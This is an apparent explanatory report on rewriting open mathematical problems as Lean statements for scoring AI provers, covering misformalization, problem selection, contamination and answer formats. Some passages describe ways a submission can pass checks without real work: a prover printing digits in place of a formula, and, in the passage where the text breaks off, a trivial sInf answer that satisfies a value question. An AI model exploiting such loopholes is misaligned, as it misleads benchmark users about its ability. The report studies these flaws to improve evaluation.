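# Turning open mathematical problems into formal statements that automated provers can be scored on

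## What a machine-checkable open problem is

A machine-checkable open problem is an unsolved mathematical question rewritten in a formal language so that a computer program can check whether a claimed proof of the answer is correct. Mathematicians normally pose problems in prose mixed with symbols, and other mathematicians judge the solutions. In a formal language, every object has a declared type and every condition is written out, so checking a proof requires no human judgment. Researchers now use collections of such problems to measure provers, which are AI systems that search for formal proofs. The measurement depends heavily on the rewriting, because a prover that proves the formal version has solved the original problem only if the two versions have the same meaning.

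### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs as source code, and Lean checks them. Lean by itself contains little mathematics. Prime numbers, graphs, limits and vector spaces are defined in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of definitions and proved theorems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a large public collection of problems in Lean, gives Mathlib as the practical reason for choosing Lean, because it is the largest formal library available and stating an advanced conjecture requires definitions of the objects involved.

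A finished theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. Here is a complete one, an identity between fractions:

```lean
theorem case_five : (4 : ℚ) / 5 = 1 / 2 + 1 / 5 + 1 / 10 := by
  norm_num
```

The formal statement runs from the first colon to the sign `:=`. The proof after it is a single call to `norm_num`, a Mathlib tactic (a small program that constructs proofs) for arithmetic with explicit numbers. The tactic produces a fully detailed derivation, which Lean passes to the kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects a proof of a given formal statement. The kernel applies the same check whether a person, a tactic or a language model found the proof, and it rejects any derivation that has a gap.

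An author who has no proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will compile the file with a warning and treat the theorem as proved. This is useful in unfinished work, and it also lets people write down an open problem as a complete statement followed by `sorry`. The placeholder adds an axiom from which anything follows, so a checker can detect it by listing the axioms a submission depends on. *Formal Conjectures* permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these are that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that related elements become equal in the quotient. To solve the problem, a prover must replace `sorry` with a proof that the kernel accepts using only those axioms.

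Machine checking provides certainty only about the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes five stages of a benchmark problem: the informal problem, its formalization, the prover's attempt, the kernel's check and the reported score. The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth stage. The original problem may be ambiguous or false, the translation may change its meaning, and the software around the kernel may count something as a proof that the kernel never properly checked.

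"Formalization" can mean translating a statement, which yields a theorem ending in `sorry`, or translating a known proof into a form the kernel accepts. People call either one autoformalization when a model does it. In this report, the term means translating statements unless proofs are specified. An open problem has no known proof to translate, so only its statement can be formalized, and the prover then has to discover a proof.

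Translating known proofs into formal ones is itself substantial work. *Formal Conjectures* lists 2,923 research-level statements that mathematicians have already solved on paper, and it records a formal proof for 42.2% of them. For the rest, the mathematics may be finished, but the collection records no Lean proof.

A statement is harder to formalize correctly without its proof, even though there is less to write. Someone who formalizes a theorem together with its proof uses each definition and hypothesis along the way, and a wrong one tends to block the proof or make it suspiciously short. An open problem has no known proof to expose such errors. The description of *Formal Conjectures* on Reservoir, Lean's package index, says that the number of formalized theorems with proofs is growing but that formalized open conjectures are lacking, and warns that formalizing a statement without a proof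 can introduce subtle inaccuracies.

### The Erdős–Straus conjecture in Lean

A subtle inaccuracy can have a large effect, as the following example shows. The Erdős–Straus conjecture claims that 4/n is always a sum of three unit fractions, which are fractions with numerator 1. The identity above is the case n = 5.

Weisstein, in *Erdős-Straus Conjecture*, gives the claim for every integer n ≥ 2 and allows the three denominators to coincide. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 242*, a page of documentation for a published Lean version, takes n > 2 and requires distinct denominators: for every n > 2 there are integers 1 ≤ x < y < z with

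4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

The two versions differ at n = 2, where 4/2 = 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2 works but three distinct unit fractions add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which is less than 2. For n > 2, requiring the fractions to be distinct makes no difference, because one can always replace a repeated pair with a distinct pair that has the same sum. A formal statement must specify one version, although a mathematician writing in prose can ignore the difference.

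The conjecture is still open. Weisstein cites a reported computer verification for every n up to 10^18, and a 2026 result by Trybushnyi that bounds how many exceptions there can be below a large number N without ruling them out. Neither result would replace the `sorry` in the following statement, which has the same conditions as the published one:

```lean
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
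    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 : ℚ) / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces n, an arbitrary natural number. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The second bracket adds a hypothesis, named `hn`, that n is greater than 2. Nothing else restricts n, so a proof has to work for every n greater than 2.

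The second line asserts that there are natural numbers x, y and z with certain properties, joined by ∧ ("and"). The conditions put the denominators in increasing order, which makes them distinct, and `1 ≤ x` excludes zero. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so if x could be 0, 1/x would also be 0 and a sum of two unit fractions would count as a sum of three.

The third line is the equation. The annotation `(4 : ℚ)` makes this 4 a rational number. Lean converts the other numbers in the equation to rationals too, so the slash means exact division. The last line stands in for the missing proof.

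Now remove the annotation:

```lean
theorem erdos_straus_nat (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

Lean also compiles this version, and the equation now looks more like the original to a mathematician. But the line no longer contains a rational number, so Lean treats every number in it as a natural number. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 7/2 is 3 and 4/5 is 0. In a smaller example from *Formal Conjectures*, `1 / 2 * 2` equals 1 in the rationals and 0 in the natural numbers.

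With rounding, the open problem becomes trivial. On the right, 1/x is 1 when x = 1 and 0 when x is 2 or more, and the same goes for y and z. On the left, 4/3 and 4/4 are both 1, and 4/n is 0 for every n from 5 upwards. Choosing x, y, z = 1, 2, 3 therefore settles n = 3 and n = 4, since 1 = 1 + 0 + 0, and choosing 2, 3, 4 settles every other n, since both sides are 0. This is a full proof, and a student could write it in Lean in a few lines. The kernel would rightly accept it, because the formal statement is true, but the proof has no bearing on the question that Erdős and Straus asked.

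The same mistake would make the formal statement of a more general conjecture easy to prove. Google DeepMind's page also includes a generalization by Schinzel, which replaces 4 with any fixed positive integer a and requires the claim to hold only when n is large enough. With rounding, a/n is 0 whenever n exceeds a, so 2, 3, 4 works again.

Nor do correct examples reliably expose the error. Barbeau, in *The 4/N Problem*, a vignette for students, opens with three true identities, and one can evaluate each of them under both kinds of division:

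| Identity | Exact division | Division that rounds down |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3 = 1/1 + 1/4 + 1/12 | 4/3 = 4/3, true | 1 = 1, true |
| 4/4 = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 | 1 = 1, true | 1 = 0, false |
| 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10 | 4/5 = 4/5, true | 0 = 0, true |

Someone who tried only n = 3 and n = 5 would see nothing wrong. The case n = 4 gives the fault away.

The second Lean version is a misformalization. *Formal Conjectures* defines the term as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, uses it in the same sense. A statement is faithful when it expresses what the person who posed the problem meant, even if the printed words differ. If a typing error in a book turns a hard question into a trivial one, a perfect Lean translation of the printed sentence is still a misformalization.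 This makes the concept hard to apply, because no program can check a statement against what Erdős had in mind, and people sometimes disagree about what he meant. A misformalization can also make a problem false or harder than its author intended. The rounding example is the most convenient kind because the error is easy to see.

### Why researchers want open problems in this form

Statements without proofs are easy to get wrong, which is a reason to test provers on theorems whose proofs are already known. Researchers mostly did that for years, but the older tests are becoming too easy to rank the strongest systems. miniF2F, a set of 488 problems at roughly the level of high-school competitions, was an early standard for formal provers. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the best systems now routinely solve over 99% of it, and that scores on tests drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates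 are heading towards the same level.

Published solutions also end up in training data, so a model's correct answer may come from memory. Some benchmark authors keep their problems secret to prevent this, but outsiders then cannot easily reproduce or criticise the results. Open problems can be public, at least at first, because there is no complete solution to memorise.

Adamczewski points out that this protection ends when someone solves the problem, since the new proof may enter the training data of later models. He suggests that comparisons exclude conjectures resolved before a model's training data ends. Even while a problem is open, a model may well have seen partial results and relevant techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, discuss the mathematician Terence Tao's point that contamination comes in degrees, from a solution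 already in print to a new combination of familiar methods. Choosing problems that really are open rules out a solution already in print, but it doesn't show that a successful proof contains a new idea.

Stating a problem in Lean also lets the kernel check each proof automatically, whereas prose proofs need human referees. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project in which AI systems write ordinary prose proofs of results that mathematicians have proved but not published. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and the organisers would need to repeat that effort for every new system. However, the referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations, which the kernel does not, and they could ask for revisions where the kernel can only reject.

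A fixed list of formal problems also provides a denominator for the success rate, which announcements of AI discoveries usually lack. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao complained, "Successes are announced and failures are not." If a laboratory publishes three solved problems, readers can learn little from that number unless they know whether it tried five problems or five thousand.

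### Checking an object instead of a proof

Some open problems can also be checked by machine without a proof assistant, because the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to verify, such as a graph with a certain property or a polynomial with prescribed behaviour. Adamczewski and Bloom call this difference in effort a generator–verifier gap. Two recent benchmarks depend on it. HorizonMath contains roughly a hundred problems that require exact formulas, better solutions to optimization problems, or objects that nobody has yet constructed. FrontierMath: Open Problems, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has 50 problems contributed by working mathematicians, each with its own verification program.

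The approach requires no knowledge of Lean from the AI system, and a mathematician can often use the object immediately. Its main limitation is that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. For the Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, a computer can quickly verify a proposed triple x, y, z for a single n, but no finite number of triples proves the conjecture. One could instead ask for a counterexample, an n for which no triple exists. There is none if the conjecture is true, and if it is false, a counterexample would be hard to verify, because x must lie between n/4 and 3n/4 and a direct search of that range is infeasible for n above 10^18.

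Any benchmark that asks for a mathematical object may include tasks that have no solution. A verifier can confirm that an object works, but it cannot credit a system that correctly concludes that no such object exists. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that between 10% and 40% of its own problems are unsolvable because the requested object does not exist, and nobody knows which ones. A score of 60% on such a set might therefore be close to the maximum or well short of it.

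Lean benchmarks can avoid this by accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. A false conjecture is then still a fair task, because a prover can earn full credit by refuting it. But Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a conjecture may in principle be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof.

An object that passes its check may still not be proven correct. HorizonMath accepts some formulas because they agree with a reference value to many decimal places, and calls them "best regarded as conjectures until proven". A system could also pass by printing the digits or disguising a numerical calculation as a formula, so HorizonMath uses a language model as a judge to exclude such answers, which reintroduces a fallible grader. The verification programs can also be faulty. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems from its set because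 their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

Adamczewski and Bloom name two drawbacks of requiring formal proofs. First, the conjecture must be expressible with Mathlib's definitions, or with short additions to them, which excludes parts of current research. Second, the score mixes two abilities, since a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Often the obstacle is a standard result that every specialist would cite but that Mathlib does not yet contain, so the model has to prove it from scratch. They think scores on their benchmark may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability.

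Misformalization adds to these problems. Adamczewski argues that it should not count against formal proof in particular, because a faulty verifier does the same damage as a faulty statement. The two withdrawn problems support his argument. The comparison is fair, but the faults occur in different places. An object benchmark can have errors in the verification program written for each problem. In a Lean benchmark, a problem-specific error is usually in the few lines of the statement or the definitions they use, where a mathematician who reads Lean can look for it before any prover starts work.

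## Choosing which open problems to formalize

The choice of problems can affect a score more than the choice of prover. Adamczewski gave several language models 100 conjectures sampled at random from his integer-sequence benchmark, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. The weakest model resolved 29, and the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, resolved 44. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Claude Fable 5 their 68 Erdős conjectures with a larger budget of $300 each, and it resolved none. Both benchmarks accept a proof or a disproof in Lean, so the gap comes mainly from how people picked the problems.

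### The Formal Conjectures collection

The largest source of formal open problems is the collection that Google DeepMind released as open-source code in May 2025. Google DeepMind invites contributors to take problems from textbooks, research papers, Wikipedia, the question site MathOverflow, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and published problem lists, such as the Kourovka Notebook of unsolved problems in group theory. A contributor picks a problem, states it in Lean, and tags it with a subject and a category. The collection therefore consists of problems that contributors noticed, thought worth formalizing and could state in Lean, rather than a sample that someone designed.

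The latest version of *Formal Conjectures* counts 7,559 statements, of which only 1,642 are open. Another 2,923 are solved research problems, and the remaining 2,994 are supporting statements, mostly small tests of definitions, with some general lemmas and textbook results.

| Source | Open | Solved | Supporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 827 | 1,943 | 654 | 3,424 |
| OEIS | 190 | 155 | 1,455 | 1,800 |
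| Wikipedia | 286 | 277 | 316 | 879 |
| Papers | 97 | 138 | 125 | 360 |
| Ben Green's open problems | 98 | 146 | 40 | 284 |
| arXiv preprints | 36 | 86 | 118 | 240 |
| Written on the Wall II (graph theory) | 9 | 54 | 108 | 171 |
| Open Quantum Problems | 28 | 22 | 77 | 127 |
| MathOverflow | 9 | 17 | 42 | 68 |
| Other | 62 | 85 | 59 | 206 |

Half of the open statements come from erdosproblems.com, a website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues many of the thousands of questions that Paul Erdős posed during the twentieth century. Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics.

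These figures count formal statements, and one problem can produce several. For example, the Hadamard conjecture says that Hadamard matrices, which are square arrays of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, exist in every size 4k. The collection's policy is to state both the general conjecture and its simplest open case, here k = 167, so a proof of the general conjecture would settle both statements. As a result, the collection now holds 827 open Erdős statements, although Bloom's website listed only 652 open problems when he chose his benchmark in 2026, and some of those had no Lean version. A prover that solves ten open statements from the collection may therefore have solved fewer than ten problems.

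The collection has grown quickly. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus prover on all 353 open Erdős statements then in the collection, fewer than half the present number. They did not select for interest or difficulty, so their success rate is for whatever problems volunteers had happened to formalize by that date.

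Of the 7,559 statements, 4,689 are tagged as number theory and 2,372 as combinatorics. The next largest subjects are convex and discrete geometry (371), linear algebra (190), algebraic geometry (180) and quantum theory (175). A statement may have more than one tag. The counts also include supporting statements, and the 1,455 that belong to integer sequences probably inflate the figure for number theory.

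### Integer sequences, selected by a model

The OEIS is a public catalogue of integer sequences that Neil Sloane began in 1964. *Sequencelib* (2026), a paper on formalizing it in Lean, reports that more than 12,000 works cite the OEIS. Contributors add conjectures to the entries, often after noticing a pattern in the computed terms. Zhi-Wei Sun proposed a typical one in 2013 about the numbers 2^k − k. For each n, let a(n) be the smallest m such that the first m of these numbers leave every possible remainder when divided by n. Sun conjectured that a(n) is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime.

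Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 conjectures from the OEIS that were open at the time. They prompted Gemini, Google's language model, to select 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. An agent built on Gemini then translated the 500 into Lean. Eight were excluded for technical reasons, leaving the 492 that Adamczewski later turned into OEIS Open.

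The prompt asked for good candidates for automated proof, so a solve rate of 30% on the 492 selected conjectures does not estimate the share of all OEIS conjectures that a model could settle. The rate for the other 2,149 might well be lower. The prompt also excluded famous problems, so the set cannot contain the kind of result that would impress most mathematicians. Gemini both selected and translated the problems, and DeepMind first tested a Gemini-based prover on them. This may have biased the selection towards problems that suited the prover, although Adamczewski found that models from other companies also did well on the set.

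Conjectures about integer sequences mostly need only whole numbers and elementary operations, so a translator has fewer complicated definitions to get wrong. Even so, Adamczewski (2026) warned in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a thread on a mailing list for OEIS enthusiasts, that he had taken the translations as they were and that some might not match the intended conjecture.

Adamczewski also tried to find out how much attention the conjectures had received. He used a language model to match each Lean statement to its OEIS entry and identify who had proposed the conjecture. The 492 conjectures concern 444 sequences and come from 127 people, but Sun alone proposed 37% of them. For 47% of the conjectures, the entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references. Where there are references, they are weak evidence that anyone has worked on the conjecture, since a paper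 may cite a sequence without considering the conjecture about it. The OEIS's volunteer editors reject contrived or uninteresting sequences, so the sequences have passed some human screening. Adamczewski concludes that most of the conjectures have probably received little attention and that their significance is uncertain.

### Erdős problems, selected by a mathematician

Bloom chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős in nearly the opposite way. He started with the 652 open problems on his website and looked for those that seemed hardest and most interesting. He also required that a solution to each problem, whether a proof or a disproof, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field if a human had produced it. He chose 65 problems, which became 68 conjectures in the benchmark, including the Erdős–Straus conjecture.

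Bloom had no target number of problems and set no upper limit on difficulty. Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his problems, in amounts that reflected how important or difficult he thought they were, but Bloom's list includes problems with no prize and omits some with large ones. Where an entry contained several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest.

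He also tried to keep the problems independent, so that solving one would not immediately solve another, but some dependence remains. Seven of the problems involve Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which different pairs always have different sums, and a single insight could conceivably settle several of them. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value. Proving any one of these conjectures refutes the other two, so an AI system that found the answer could earn three of the 68 points.

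Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his website as a benchmark. Its problems differ enormously in difficulty, importance and how much work people had put into them. Many that AI systems solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them. The solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques, so the number of such successes is weak evidence of research ability.

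Three later solutions changed Bloom's view. The best known concerns the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep, and reports that the solution used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The unit distance problem and the other two, numbers 146 and 183 on the website, were famous in their fields and had been studied in numerous papers. Bloom still thinks the full list is too uneven to serve as a benchmark. He instead named in advance the open problems whose solutions might have a similar impact.

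He calls the selection "very personal and subjective" and admits a heavy bias towards his own favourite topics and those of Erdős. A reader who distrusts his taste can inspect the list, which takes only a few minutes to read. It is much harder to review 2,649 conjectures and judge why a model discarded four-fifths of them.

### What Mathlib can state, and which fields it favours

The need for formal definitions restricts some fields far more than others. Mathlib usually already has the definitions needed for a conjecture about integers, but other fields require more preparation. For example, the Google DeepMind collection includes Robin Hartshorne's 1974 conjecture that every vector bundle of rank 2 on complex projective space of dimension 7 or more splits into two simpler pieces. The Lean version takes only a few lines, but it uses formal definitions of projective space, vector bundles,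 rank and splitting. If any of these were missing, the contributor would have to write it first.

Contributors to the collection have written 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks, including hypergraph Ramsey numbers, Turing machines and several notions of the density of a set of integers. Keeping these files in the collection lets contributors state a conjecture that needs them without first waiting for a Mathlib review, a monthly release and an upgrade of the collection. Some of the material is also too specialised for a general library. Somebody still has to work out the right definitions.

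The fields of the problems therefore reflect what Lean can express as well as what interests mathematicians. By contrast, the 46 mathematical problems in *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a benchmark of open problems in mathematics and physics, include 12 in combinatorics and discrete mathematics, 8 in geometry and topology, 7 in algebraic geometry and commutative algebra, 6 in analysis and related areas, and only 5 in number theory. One problem is to find a particular structure on Voevodsky's category of geometric motives. Stating this problem in Lean would require formal definitions of the category and of everything used to construct it.

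The tilt toward number theory and combinatorics has causes besides Mathlib. Erdős worked mainly in those fields, so a collection that takes half its open statements from him will favor them however good the library becomes. Explicit conjectures are also more common in some fields than in others. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures extracted from recent preprints, and most of these conjectures come from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry. The first two are also among the three leading fields in the DeepMind collection, but algebraic geometry accounts for only 180 of its 7,559 statements, plausibly because its problems are hard to state in Lean.

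This imbalance between fields affects scores because provers also depend on Mathlib for the theorems they use in proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes are concentrated in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where the library is mature. The fields with the most formal problems are thus also those where Mathlib helps current provers most. A score on these sets probably overstates how well the same system would do on open problems across mathematics.

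### Problems that someone had already solved

The label "open" means that nobody involved knows of a solution, which is weaker than saying that no solution exists. Ralf Stephan compiled *Prove or Disprove. 100 Conjectures from the OEIS* in 2004, after two years of work on the encyclopedia, and warned that "it is quite possible that a few are already in the literature." He had not checked, because he was outside a university and had no access to subscription journals.

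A frozen subset of the DeepMind collection gives some idea of how common the error is. The maintainers drew 100 statements uniformly at random from those marked open and have since reclassified 17 as solved. Fourteen of these were solved by new work, but the other three had already been settled in the literature. If the same 3% applied to all 1,642 open statements, about 50 would be mislabelled. That estimate is rough because the sample is small, and it counts only errors that somebody has found.

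If a problem is mislabelled as open, its solution may be in a model's training data. The model's Lean proof would still be valid, and perhaps useful as the first formal version, but it would not be a discovery. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof does not establish that a result is new. A claim of novelty requires a separate search for earlier work.

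The risk of labelling a solved problem as open is greatest for neglected problems. When dozens of specialists are working on a famous conjecture, one of them is likely to notice a solution. Specialists are not watching a conjecture attached to an OEIS entry with no references, and an equivalent result may exist under another name in a paper that never mentions the sequence. Searching the literature for all 492 conjectures in advance would take a lot of work. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead counted a conjecture as resolved only after manually confirming that it was correctly formalized and previously unproven. This protects the list of successes, but mislabelled problems can stay indefinitely among those not yet resolved.

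### How far models can enlarge the supply

Translating statements by hand is no longer a bottleneck, because models can do it. A model wrote the Lean versions of the 492 sequence conjectures, and most recent submissions to the DeepMind collection involve AI tools. These tools can also fill gaps in what volunteers choose to formalize. In the Erdős benchmark, 17 of Bloom's 65 problems had no statement in the DeepMind collection, so volunteers had left out about a quarter of the problems he considered most interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom produced the missing statements with an automated pipeline, and Bloom reviewed each one. Since this worked, gaps in Mathlib cannot have made those 17 problems impossible to formalize.

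New mathematics preprints contain plenty of open conjectures. To build OpenConjecture, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* used a program to extract passages marked as conjectures from these preprints, and a small language model, GPT-5 Mini, to judge whether each was posed as an open question. A snapshot from June 2026, mostly of papers posted since the start of February, had 3,030 conjectures that the model labelled open. Removing papers whose main subject was not mathematics left 2,261. A stronger model then rejected 337 of these (15%) as not being real open conjectures, leaving 1,924, which is still more than the number of open statements in the DeepMind collection. A pipeline that made only one pass would have kept the 337 that the stronger model rejected.

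Computer programs can also generate the open problems. AlphaProof Nexus proved a conjecture about spanning trees that Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures in graph theory, produced in 1996. If programs generate conjectures and models translate them into formal statements, the number of formal open problems has no obvious limit in the fields that Mathlib covers well.

Formalizing more problems does not show which ones matter. In Lean, Sun's conjecture about 2^k − k and the Erdős–Straus conjecture look much alike, since each is a few lines about natural numbers followed by `sorry`. Bloom's test depends on who has tried the problem, what partial results exist, and what else would follow from a solution, none of which appears in those lines. A language model can estimate some of this from the literature. GPT-5 Mini scored each conjecture in OpenConjecture for interest, and Adamczewski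 suggests that future benchmarks use language models to look for problems that have received considerable attention. But past attention is an imperfect guide to importance, and a model's ranking can be checked only against the opinions of mathematicians, who disagree. Bloom expects that every mathematician interested in Erdős problems would draw up a different list. The maintainers of the DeepMind collection plan to let users vote on the difficulty and significance of each conjecture, which would at least record the disagreement.

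Neither kind of benchmark tests the ability to find questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their problems measure only the ability to solve them, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part.

### Large samples and short lists

The best argument for formalizing many open problems with little selection is that nobody knows beforehand which ones a prover can solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues had to run their prover on all 353 Erdős statements to find the few it could solve, and they describe this search as a significant expense. Results on a random sample, unlike those on a list of favourites, also support claims about the population the sample came from. A set that includes easier problems can distinguish systems of different strength. Four of the five models tested on Bloom's 68 conjectures scored zero, so the benchmark cannot rank those four.

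The 492 sequence conjectures amount to fewer than 492 independent tests, because some are closely related. At least six of those that models have resolved, all proposed by Peter Bala, assert the same kind of congruence for different sequences, namely that for primes p ≥ 5, the terms a(np^k) and a(np^(k−1)) leave the same remainder when divided by p^(3k). A model with a good method for one may do well on the whole family. Random sampling does not fix this, because the sample reproduces the repetition and bias in the population. The same is true of a random draw from the DeepMind collection, where a problem with five open variants has five chances of being selected.

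An expert can read every statement on a short list, choose the right version of an ambiguous question and confirm that the problem is still open. Each success then deserves attention by itself. If a system resolves two of Bloom's problems, mathematicians will want to study both proofs, whereas resolving two more of the 492 sequence conjectures mainly raises its score by 0.4 percentage points. However, the result depends on one person's judgement, and there may be real progress that a long run of zeros doesn't show.

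The large set is currently more useful for tracking improvement from one model to the next, as long as nobody reads its percentage as a share of research mathematics. Testing whether AI systems can answer questions that mathematicians care about requires something like Bloom's list. The maintainers of the DeepMind collection now offer both kinds of set. They have added to their random sample of 100 open statements a second set of 100, chosen for mathematical impact and for high confidence that the Lean version is correct. Requiring that confidence will make the set more reliable, but it may also favour problems with simple definitions and so strengthen the tilt towards number theory and combinatorics.

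## Writing the formal statement of a question nobody has answered

A formalizer writing an open problem in Lean may not know the direction of the claim or the value of a constant in it, both of which the literature supplies for a proved theorem. The formal statement therefore has to allow every answer that might be right and exclude answers that carry no information.

### Yes-or-no questions

If a file contains `theorem foo : P := by sorry` and P is false, no prover can replace the `sorry` with a proof. The kernel cannot report that P is false, so to refute P a prover has to prove a different theorem, ¬P ("not P"). A task built on an open problem must therefore accept a proof of either P or ¬P.

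Experts cannot reliably predict whether a conjecture is true or false. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi asked about infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite (colourable with two colours). They suspected that for every function f(n) tending to infinity, however slowly, some graph needs infinitely many colours even though every n-vertex subgraph can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) edges. Adamczewski and Bloom report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for some slowly growing f, three colours are enough for every graph that meets this condition. A benchmark that accepted only proofs of the conjecture would have included an impossible task.

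The negation has to cover the whole statement, including whatever comes before the colon. In the Lean version of the Erdős–Straus conjecture, n and the hypothesis 2 < n come before the colon. The correct negation is that at least one n greater than 2 has no suitable triple x, y, z. Putting ¬ only after the colon gives the claim that no n greater than 2 has a suitable triple, which is false at n = 5.

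A single theorem of the form `P ∨ ¬P` ("P or not P") covers both outcomes but is useless for scoring, because the law of excluded middle proves it for every P. *How to formalize "compute this expression" exercises?* (Tao, 2025) describes a subtler way to cover both outcomes, for the "prove or disprove" exercises in Tao's real analysis textbook. The student constructs an element of the type `Decidable P`, which is either a proof of P labelled `isTrue` or a proof of ¬P labelled `isFalse`. Lean's axiom of choice supplies such an element for any P without revealing its label, so a comment tells the student to start with one of the two labels. A benchmark would have to enforce that instruction rather than leave it in a comment.

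*Formal Conjectures* at first used a placeholder of its own, `answer(sorry)`. In that style, the Erdős–Straus question looks like this:

```lean
theorem erdos_straus_question :
    (∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 : ℚ) / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z) ↔ answer(sorry) := by
  sorry
```

The solver replaces `answer(sorry)` with True or False and then proves the equivalence. Since `P ↔ True` is equivalent to P and `P ↔ False` to ¬P, one theorem covers both outcomes. Contributors used this form when the source asked a question, and wrote P by itself when the source made an assertion. In a chat thread that Firsching opened about the collection (*Discussion*, 2025), another contributor, Eric Wieser, explained this choice by saying that many conjectures have an expected outcome, which the wording often reflects.

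A solver could fill the placeholder with the proposition P itself, producing the trivial statement `P ↔ P`, so somebody had to check that the answer was literally True or False. According to Google DeepMind's documentation page *FormalConjectures.Util.Answer*, Lean read an unfilled yes-or-no answer as True by default, so a prover that could only fill in proofs was working on the affirmative version unless someone set up the negation separately.

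One of the two reasons *Formal Conjectures* gives for abandoning the form is that it complicated checking with outside tools such as Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator accepts a submission only if its theorem is identical to a trusted copy, and writing an answer inside the theorem changes it.

The other reason is that contributors can easily put quantifiers outside the equivalence when they belong inside it. Suppose a contributor introduces n and 2 < n before the colon and puts only the existence of x, y and z inside the equivalence. With True as the answer, the theorem is still the conjecture, but with False it becomes the claim that no n greater than 2 has a suitable triple. If the conjecture fails only at some very large n, neither version is provable, so the task has no solution even though the question has an answer. An early Lean version of Erdős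 Problem 274, on splitting a group into cosets of different sizes, introduced the group before the colon until contributors moved it inside the equivalence.

The current form states P directly and attaches a label:

```lean
@[question]
theorem is_P_true : P := by
  sorry
```

The label `@[question]` marks a problem that appears as a question in the source, and it does not change the theorem. A prover tries to prove the statement P or its negation. If the negation turns out to be provable, the maintainers replace P with ¬P in the file.

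The simpler form does not by itself define a disproof for Comparator. In *Checking disproofs with comparator*, Olšák (2026) asked the tool's developers to support disproofs. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, advised writing a second challenge with "not" in front of the statement. He refused to add options because he wanted the meaning of a pass to stay perfectly clear.

Negating a statement by writing "not" in front of it is slightly too strict in some cases. Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes, and a theorem about all types may be stated for every level. A failure at one level should be enough to refute such a theorem, but Lean cannot express "at some level" inside a statement, so the negated theorem requires a failure at every level. Olšák proposed letting the solver choose the level, but saw no strong practical need for it.

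### Questions that ask for a value

Other problems ask for a number, a function or a set. For "what is the least n with P(n)?", *Formal Conjectures* puts the unknown value in a companion definition:

```lean
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
  sorry
```

`IsLeast S a` means that a belongs to S and that no element of S is smaller. A solver who believes the answer is 42 writes 42 in the definition, then has to prove that P(42) holds and that P fails for every smaller number. Because the value is kept out of the theorem, the maintainers can reset the definition to `sorry` once the problem is solved and test whether another system finds the answer, without changing the theorem.

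Unfortunately, a solver can also write this:

```lean
noncomputable def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | P n}

theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer :=
  ⟨Nat.sInf_mem h, fun _ hm => Nat.sInf_le hm⟩
```

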